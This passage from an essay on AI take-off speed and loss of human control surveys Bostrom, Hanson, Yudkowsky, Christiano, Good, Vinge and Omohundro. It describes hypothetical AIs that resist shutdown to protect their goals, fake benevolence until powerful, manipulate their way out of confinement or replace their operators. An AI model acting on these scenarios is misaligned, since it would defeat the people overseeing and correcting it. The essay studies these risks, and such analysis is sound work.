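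This is good evidence that small changes to a mind's design can matter enormously, but much weaker evidence about the speed of a take-off. Tomasik points out that no child in that long transition was vastly more intelligent than its parents. People developed nuclear engineering tens of thousands of years after the brain that made it possible had evolved, by building on knowledge passed down to them. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might absorb such knowledge quickly, since so much of it is already in writing, but we cannot infer how quickly from human evolution.

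### What Bostrom's formula leaves open

Bostrom's 2014 formula, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is true by definition whether the rise is sudden or gradual, so it is not evidence for either. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, which the formula does not specify.

The formula also does not specify where the effort comes from. If an AI relies entirely on itself, doubling its ability doubles the effort that goes into improving it. If it instead draws on a worldwide pool of research, to which it contributes a thousandth, doubling its ability enlarges the pool by only 0.1 per cent, and its competitors can use the addition too. A self-reliant AI might therefore pull far ahead of everyone else, while one that shares a pool could not do so until it supplied much of the pool itself. But the self-reliant AI also starts with only a thousandth as much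 effort behind it, so it might never catch up.

### One project against the rest of the world

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a single project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson began the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

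Hanson's best real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, long before most people had used them. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

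Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team gained too little from each round of improvement. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor could use its output to make its next improvement. Engelbart's tools made the work easier, but their users had the same brains as before. His own example was the human brain, which let one species take over the world without sharing its advantage with any other.

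Hanson replied to examples like this that information now leaks much more easily. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results because people could copy what worked. He listed factors that would spread the gains from an innovation, such as common standards and firms that buy from one another, and factors that would concentrate them, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added other factors. For example, an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, whereas several competitors can use the same good design at once. Hanson said he did not see why past success would help an AI win again any more than it helps a human team with good tools.

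Engelbart's tools are a weak precedent for a machine that does all of its own research, because they helped people with only part of theirs. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer. A machine that ran ten thousand copies of itself could act as its own community of builders, but it would still lack the users who find out what goes wrong in practice. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson also recalls that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Tomasik also reports J. Storrs Hall's objection that an AI improving itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik finds this convincing but warns that an AI that sold itself as useful software would spread to many computers, and might then seize control of infrastructure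 even if it were no more intelligent than a human.

Hanson's alternative is gradual but still fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention built on the last, as the steam engine built on gears and the railway on the steam engine. But Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months, compared with every 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth.

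*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could improve rapidly without any machine rewriting itself. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that AI research consists of many tasks, which separate systems can automate bit by bit. Better systems speed up the work that produces the next ones, so the field as a whole improves recursively. He calls the eventual result "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can perform almost any task, including developing new services. Drexler considers this automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

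In Drexler's picture, people could guide and monitor the work from outside the main research loop without slowing it down. By the time someone built a strongly self-modifying agent, superintelligent services would already exist and could help to contain it. This outcome depends partly on what developers choose to build. Drexler argues that a single general agent would offer no compelling value over a set of services, but a developer who disagreed could build one anyway. He accepts that the services could make such an agent easier to build.

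### Whether a weaker version comes first

In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition of slow take-off that anyone could check against economic statistics. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling over four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow take-off would be the fastest growth in history. Bostrom would probably not call it slow. According to AI Impacts, he defines a slow take-off as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

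Christiano, as quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Extreme growth should therefore follow a period of merely very rapid growth, and whoever builds the most powerful AI will do so in a world that weaker systems have already changed.

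Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will precede a powerful one, but denies that its effect must be nearly as large. He argues from earlier cases. Fermi's reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it produced little power then. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not simply fly more slowly than their Flyer. DeepMind's AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Chimpanzee brains share most of the human brain's design, yet chimpanzees have less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

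Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every system useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still shows that a small addition to a narrow mind can produce a very general one, and that developers might find such a design before weaker systems have spread through the economy. Christiano gives a good reason to think that developers will exploit whatever weaker systems can do, but this doesn't show how much that is. If nearly all the value comes from systems above some threshold of ability, developers will get little from weaker ones, however hard they try.

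Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would show up in growth statistics in time. A machine that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval and production take months. In 2021 he mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related objection that AI could develop slowly and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose the rest of the economy always produces 100 units a year, while AI's output starts at 0.05 units and quadruples every year. After five years AI produces about 51 units, and total output has grown by only half. In the sixth year AI's output reaches about 205 units and the total doubles. Total output had not doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this is not a slow take-off by Christiano's definition, even though AI's output grew at the same rate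 throughout.

A rise without jumps can still be fast. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, estimates take-off speed from the computing power needed to train an AGI with 2020 methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. The blog compares this rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

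### How often past technologies have jumped

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appeal to the history of technology, and the research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how often that history contains jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected data on 38 trends and expressed each departure from a trend in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation counted discontinuities of more than ten years, called those of more than a hundred years large, and judged a discontinuity robust if it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

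| | More than 10 years | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 12 out of 38 trends, or 32 per cent, is a loose upper limit on how common large, robust jumps are in technology generally.

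The ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) include the first intercontinental missile, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a high-temperature superconductor and the Pyramid of Djoser. The pyramid shows how much the measure depends on the earlier rate of progress. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres, so a pyramid of 62.5 metres was thousands of years ahead of the trend. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate would have to be far larger relative to what came before.

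Some of these cases support Yudkowsky's claim that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record rose about fourfold at once. Missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace adds that someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

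Other findings favour Christiano. Nuclear weapons represented roughly seven thousand years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. Trends in such features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Christiano uses world output, which is very far from a single product feature.

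The two AI trends contained no discontinuity of more than ten years. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. But the image-recognition trend before AlexNet covered just two years, and neither AlexNet nor the chess programs did AI research, so the survey offers little direct evidence about machines that improve themselves. Grace also found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If this quick observation holds up, a jump in AI would be a warning that faster progress was likely to follow.

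### What pacing can do in each case

Pacing means limiting the speed of AI development so that testing and safeguards can keep up. Its effectiveness depends on how much a system changes between tests. Suppose a thorough safety test takes three months. If AI ability doubles once a year, developers can complete four tests per doubling and correct the errors they find in each. If it doubles every week, the system will be about 8,000 times as capable by the time the first results arrive, and those results will be out of date. Developers would then have to prepare everything before the rise began, and their safeguards would have to work the first time.

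Small steps do not guarantee safety either. Fermi had calculated that his reactor would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, so his team inserted rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium as it added the 57th. He then had one rod pulled out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and settled. Before the last pull, of twelve inches, he announced that the level would keep climbing. It did, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky points out that Fermi could do this because he understood the atoms in his pile. Someone who kept adding uranium and trusted the earlier readings could have caused a disaster.

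AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting where a threshold lies. Unlike uranium, an AI might also work around its restraints. Pacing development would give developers time to look for such a theory and to notice trouble, but testing in small steps is reliable only if a system's behaviour at one step is a good guide to its behaviour at the next.

A gradual rise also helps only if people use the time it gives them. Christiano expected the world to be in upheaval, and probably alarmed, before the most powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky was sceptical because, during the Covid pandemic, regulators stayed slow and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He also thought that an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions would wait until it could hide them all. In that case, a gradual rise in ability would not produce gradual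 warnings.

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky also matters for who would have to slow down. If one project could outgrow the rest of the world, its own developers would have to hold back, and caution elsewhere would do little to help. If improvements come from many laboratories and firms that copy one another, a developer who pauses alone barely slows the field, although developers have more chances to learn from one another's mistakes.

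## Why a fast rise was expected to end human control

Several early writers concluded that people would lose control of a self-improving machine unless they had made it safe beforehand. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A system that keeps improving will come to outthink the people who oversee it.
2. Its goals may differ from theirs, because intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
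3. Almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself, keep that goal and gather resources.
4. People who find a mistake in its goals after that point will be unable to correct it.
5. Safety measures must therefore be in place before the rise begins.

Good and Vinge argued for the first step, Bostrom for the second and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the third. None of these steps requires a fast rise, but speed matters in the fourth because it determines how long people have to find a mistake before they can no longer fix it.

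### Switches and locked rooms

In 1951 Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments. Good (1970) warned in *Some future social repercussions of computers* that this would not be so simple. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good's ultraintelligent machine advises on the appointment of its own operators and recommends well-paid older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It encourages ridicule of its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, arranges for them to be imprisoned or executed.

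Good's machine gets rid of the people who might switch it off, so it never has to disable the switch. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. In 1959 he had already written that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association to do this.

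Vinge made a similar case against confinement. By his account, Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers and safely examine its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house and having only limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within some years, as the prisoner experienced them, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the captors.

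The prisoner in this comparison is no more intelligent than the captors, so Vinge's argument relies on speed of thought and on the captors' willingness to take advice. A machine whose advice nobody acted on would be easier to confine, but there would be little point in building it. Vinge also assumes that there is a way out, since more time to think would not help otherwise. He expected built-in rules to fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

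### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that people should not count on a machine smarter than everyone to do what they want. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to calculating the decimals of pi, or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

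Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily recognise what is morally right and act on it. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This argument does not rely on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, which would support the same conclusion. It shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but not how likely one is. That depends on what developers try to build and how well they succeed. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

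Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how people might choose a bad goal by accident. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its unsaleable bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted.

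Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expect harm to come from indifference rather than malice. An AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. It could, for example, take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own goal.

### Why many goals would lead to the same behaviour

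In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. It cannot win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power and money would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire both. Its goal does not include avoiding harm to people. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that such a system would have reasons to copy itself, use its resources more efficiently and eventually redesign itself completely.

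Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off for good today. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins. A precaution that removed the risk but took up the time of five wins would therefore gain it 95 wins on average. This gives the robot a reason to take the precaution even though it places no value on survival for its own sake. It would have no such reason if its goal covered only the current game, or if its designers had made it count resistance as a loss of more than 95 wins.

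The robot would also resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allows three exceptions to this drive to preserve goals. A system might have an unusual goal that refers to its own contents. It might delete part of a goal to save storage space. Or it might deter an enemy by adopting and revealing a new desire to retaliate even when doing so harms itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues also see goal preservation as an opportunity. They point out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and that an AI that started with good goals would likewise try to keep them. Much would therefore depend on whether the system's goals were good or bad when it became powerful.

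Bostrom presents a more cautious version. He thinks "drive" wrongly suggests a felt urge, and notes that people have good reasons to file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. According to his *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate aims would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend into the future. He also accepts that an agent that can't acquire resources easily may not find them worth the effort, and that rivals of similar power complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands.

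But a modest goal might offer less protection than it seems. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue as long as no other action served its goal better.

### Why a late correction might fail

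To correct a mistake in a system's goals, people have to notice it and then change the system, and both could be difficult. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it could not achieve those goals if people destroyed it. Lukeprog finds a similar idea in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a program fakes its own death and gathers power in secret. Bostrom imagines a pi-calculating machine that promotes human welfare because doing so helps it calculate, then turns on people once it expects to produce more decimals without them. If a system behaves well only because that serves its other goals, even excellent test results are weak evidence of what it will do when its circumstances change.

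An AI could also damage its own goals while improving itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues suppose that it may have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophic error. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63 per cent. Making a million changes in a 48-hour weekend would mean nearly six a second. Over ten years, it would mean about 270 a day, so developers could test each day's batch and return to an earlier version if something went wrong.

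Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the first AI able to do research as well as people might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. They wanted those measures built into the AI from the start, which was the purpose of Friendly AI.

### What speed adds

Wiener was concerned with how fast machines think, which is separate from how fast they improve. He argued that even a machine less intelligent than humans could finish a task long before people understood its methods, so their criticism would come too late. By 1960, checkers programs that learned from experience could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought people could avoid disaster only if their understanding of machines kept pace with what the machines could do. He compared the problem to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry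 water and cannot stop it. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. An operator needs an off-switch, but also needs to learn in time that something is wrong.

A slower rise would not solve the problem of controlling a superior intelligence. Wiener suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master rather than obeyed him. The Roman could have watched his slave for years without realising this. A badly aimed superintelligence might likewise escape control even if it had taken ten years to develop. A ten-year rise would still help, because for much of that time the system would be weaker than the people trying to correct it.

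Two hypothetical AI systems start with human-level intelligence and the same mistake in their goals, but one takes ten years to become superintelligent and the other takes a weekend.

| Remedy | Over ten years | Over a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers can correct and retest many versions while the system is too weak to resist | A training run that takes weeks cannot finish in time |
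| Law | Governments can pass new rules and inspect developers | Only existing laws apply, with almost no time to enforce them |
| Rival systems | Other developers can build comparable systems to monitor or contain it | Only systems already running can help, and it soon surpasses them |
| Public response | Users, staff and voters can see failures and demand a halt | Few people outside the project know about it before it is over |

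Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath. Sociopaths make up an estimated 4 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of prisoners, but laws and enforcement usually keep them from causing harm. He therefore wants developers to give machines cooperative goals and society to build a similar legal system for them. He suggests that a criminal AI might agree to make obeying the law one of its goals in order to avoid imprisonment. This would work only while someone could still imprison it, which might be years in a slow rise and hours in a fast one.

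The ten-year remedies could fail too. Retraining might leave a bad goal in place and teach the system to hide it, and rival systems might share a mistake if their developers had copied one another's methods. But people would have several chances to discover such failures.

### Whether real systems would have these drives

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the options its designers defined. A chess program searches through possible moves, and protecting its power supply is not one of them. With more computing power, it would search through more moves. The objection is correct for ordinary chess programs, and it refutes the idea that computing power alone would make one dangerous.

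Omohundro's robot, however, chooses actions in the physical world, where it can be unplugged. Omohundro (2016) sums up his reply in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you cannot play while you are off. This assumes that the system has a lasting goal about the world. In his earlier talk, Omohundro contrasted a robot that aims to win games with one that aims to increase the number in its internal record of wins. The second robot could change the number and never play. An AI that writes software and operates a computer has far more options than a chess program, so the objection about limited options is much weaker for it, though whether it has a lasting goal is a separate question.

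Omohundro tried to answer that question with economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, wasting time and energy. A theorem about rational choice shows that an agent is open to this kind of exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent set of preferences. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their inconsistencies and so converge on this design. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing the problem. If he is right, some capable systems may never become single-minded pursuers of one goal.

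Today's language models are hard to place in this dispute because they learn from human writing and feedback, and nobody writes a list of preferences into them. A model that resists shutdown in an experiment might be protecting its task, as Omohundro would predict. It might also be imitating characters in its training text or following an instruction to finish the job. Experimenters can partly separate these explanations by varying whether shutdown would prevent the task and whether the instructions allow shutdown. If resistance appeared only when shutdown threatened the task, that would support Omohundro. If a one-line instruction removed that resistance, the drive would be real but easy to counteract. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking ability, but these incidents are weak evidence about systems with harmless tasks because the tests called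 for hacking.

### From research ability to power

A machine that surpassed everyone at AI research would still have no physical means of acting on the world. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe superintelligent AIs that radically alter their environment, but they suppose that these AIs have access to widespread data networks and autonomous robots. Research ability also might not bring political or social skill because, as Chalmers warned, one capacity could explode without another.

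Good's machine and Wiener's philosopher gain power without physical strength, because people act on what they say. Both examples are plausible, but both would take time, because officials must appoint operators and factories must build the robots that replace those operators. The need for physical power is therefore a better objection to a takeover within a weekend than to an eventual loss of control. A system might become superintelligent in a weekend and still depend for years on power stations that people run. That delay would help people only if they knew what the system was doing, and it would be shorter if they had already connected factories and power stations to AI.

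### Losing control slowly

Good's account of the off-switch does not require a hard take-off. His machine gains control through appointments, salaries and public opinion, and each of its recommendations could look reasonable to the people who accept it.

Lukeprog also quotes a 1966 argument by Cade, who expected governments to build superhuman machines and use them to make major policy decisions. A government that limited the information its machine received would get worse advice, but one that set no limits would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Cade thought any major nation led by such a machine would quickly dominate the world, so the others would have to hand over control as well or accept its domination. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

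In Cade's account, humans could lose control even if the machines improved slowly and nobody was deceived. Governments could see what was happening and would have years to pass laws or limit the machines' role. But each would be reluctant to act alone, fearing that a rival would keep its machine in charge and overtake it.

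## Who urged slow steps, who predicted them and who wanted speed

Cade thought that rivalry between nations guaranteed that somebody would try to build a superhuman machine. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he adds that if Western countries held back, a country more used to dictatorship would go ahead. This was a prediction, and he called it an "awful dilemma". Other early writers asked for restraint but didn't expect it, and several wanted the machine as soon as possible.

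The claim that early researchers "expected caution" can therefore mean that they recommended caution to developers, that they predicted developers would be cautious, or that they had in mind a machine designed to wait for people to check it before improving further. A writer can hold any one of these views without the others. Someone who expects recklessness has more reason to recommend caution, and in 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could wait but also wanted its developers to hurry. If developers raced ahead, that would refute the prediction but not the recommendation.

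### Calls for restraint

In his 1863 essay, Butler urged "war to the death" against machines, with no exceptions. But he observed that people were giving machines greater power every day, and he predicted that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy".

Good's proposal of 1970 was much milder. He accepted that an ultraintelligent machine might be unlikely to arrive soon, but thought its effects, good or bad, would be so large that it was not too early to discuss them. He asked for a discussion of safeguards by 1980 but proposed no limit on the speed of research. In 1982 he suggested that designing an ethical machine might require answers to philosophical problems that people were nowhere near solving after 2,500 years, so he would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. Most cautious engineers would reverse that order, which requires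 people to switch the machine on before they know how to make it ethical.

In *Wired* magazine in 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern call to stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, which he called *relinquishment*. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) and intelligent robots.

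Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild. He instead proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to the view that technological progress as a whole should slow down. He put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting".

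### The case for building it early

Good began his 1965 paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, links this to the dangers of the time, such as the nuclear arms race, and to Good's years as a codebreaker, when computing machines had helped to win a war. Good wrote that the machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men", as well as those the machines themselves caused. In 1962 he had named two problems machines would cause, overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once robots did the work.

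Good also saw little reason to stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money could buy an ultraintelligent one. If so, developers would have a financial reason to go straight past the human level, where a careful project would most want to pause.

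The roboticist Hans Moravec asked in 1988 why anyone should "rush headlong" into an era of machines that threaten human existence. He answered that we have very little choice if our culture is to survive, because sooner or later there will be a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. He argued that a larger and more capable culture can deal with larger dangers, which are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

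The mathematics behind this is sound. If a culture has a 1 per cent risk of destruction in every century, its chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about 0.004 per cent. If it grows quickly enough to halve the risk each century, its future risks add up to about 2 per cent, which leaves a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. But this leaves out the risk from the machines that make the growth possible. On the same figures, postponing the growth by a century to make the machines safe would lower the culture's chance of survival by only about one percentage point. Moravec was also writing about the survival of a culture, which could continue after humans had died out.

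Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they did. If superintelligence arrived before nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help with uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, which some people might think a safer route to superintelligence.

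Care takes time, so those two aims conflict, and Bostrom gave no figures for weighing them. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that success would remove nine-tenths of the risk from nanotechnology. The alternative is to spend longer making superintelligence safer and build it after nanotechnology arrives.

| Risk from nanotechnology if it comes first | Chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first | Delay is better if it cuts the risk from superintelligence to below |
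|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 2% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 16.2% |
| 1% | 79.9% | 19.3% |

If the risk from nanotechnology is 20 per cent, delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than nine-tenths of the danger from superintelligence, but if the risk is 1 per cent, removing a twentieth is more than enough. The case for speed is therefore strong for people who are very afraid of something else or who think extra time would do little to make AI safer, and both were true of Yudkowsky in 2001.

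### Why Yudkowsky opposed regulation in 2001

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign. Selective support means choosing a technology and trying to accelerate it. He preferred this partly because it starts to work with the first supporter, while a ban needs a great deal of political power to have any effect. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because Friendly AI could help with later dangers, and because AI was the only one of these technologies that people could give a conscience.

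He also thought that waiting would make AI more dangerous. As computers improve, researchers can rely more on brute force and need less insight to build an AI. Faster computers do not make it easier to make the AI Friendly, because that depends on understanding. If AI arrived when computers were only just powerful enough, its builders would have to be exceptionally able, and so would have the best chance of making it safe. Much later, any good hacker might be able to build one, or one might arise by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after computers became powerful enough.

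This argument leaves out part of the benefit of delay. Yudkowsky assumed that a theory of Friendliness would be equally hard to invent however fast computers became. If so, people who work on it for an extra twenty years should get closer to solving it. The delay would be harmful only if computing advanced faster than they did, a reasonable fear in 2001, when very few people were working on the problem.

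Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He thought that a world united enough to give up AI could more easily end hunger, and he proposed that it first give up nuclear weapons as a test. He argued that even if most governments banned AI, computers would keep improving until the states that refused could build it, then smaller groups, and finally one person in a basement. The ban would also push projects out of public view, stop researchers from sharing ideas about safety, and give the lead to people who cared less about safety.

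He used a numerical example to show how fear could lead people to choose badly. One policy carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Another, a ban, has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the danger completely, but otherwise leads to a 90 per cent risk. People who find all such risks equally unacceptable may choose the ban, although its total risk of extinction is 85.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If the ban had a 90 per cent chance of working, the total risk would be 9 per cent and the ban would be the better policy.

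He objected to regulation partly because he expected legislators to choose rules that sounded convincing, such as unbreakable "Asimov Laws" modelled on those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he thought would fail. Official approval of any one theory, including his own, would also make it harder to improve. He thought a review board could help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He also did not think a court could tell whether a project had obeyed. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into separate, well-defined parts. Programmers who do not understand the idea can be made to write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

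A serious objection to laws about how an AI works inside is that compliance is hard to check. The objection is much weaker against laws about pace, because an inspector doesn't need to understand any theory of Friendliness to confirm that a developer waited six months between versions. But Yudkowsky would not have welcomed a law about pace either, because he feared that delay would help less careful projects. Even in his own proposal for a machine that waits for its programmers, he wanted the wait to be short compared with the developers' lead over their rivals.

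### Good and Yudkowsky change their minds

In 1998, when Good was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. According to Barrat, who received a copy from Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

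These few sentences show that Good no longer believed that early construction would save humanity, though they come from a playful note and "suspects" is a cautious word, so they do not amount to a new theory. He did not recommend slowing down there, because he thought competition would make that impossible. Cade had given the same reason in 1966, a year after Good's paper appeared.

Yudkowsky changed his mind much earlier in his career. His September 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that they would have been disastrous. By 2001 he had accepted that Friendly AI was a problem to solve, but he had not really believed that he could fail, and he had constructed careful arguments for going ahead "at full speed". He then decided not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is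 safe". He also admits that this was hard to say in a field where researchers lost status if they were not ready to write code.

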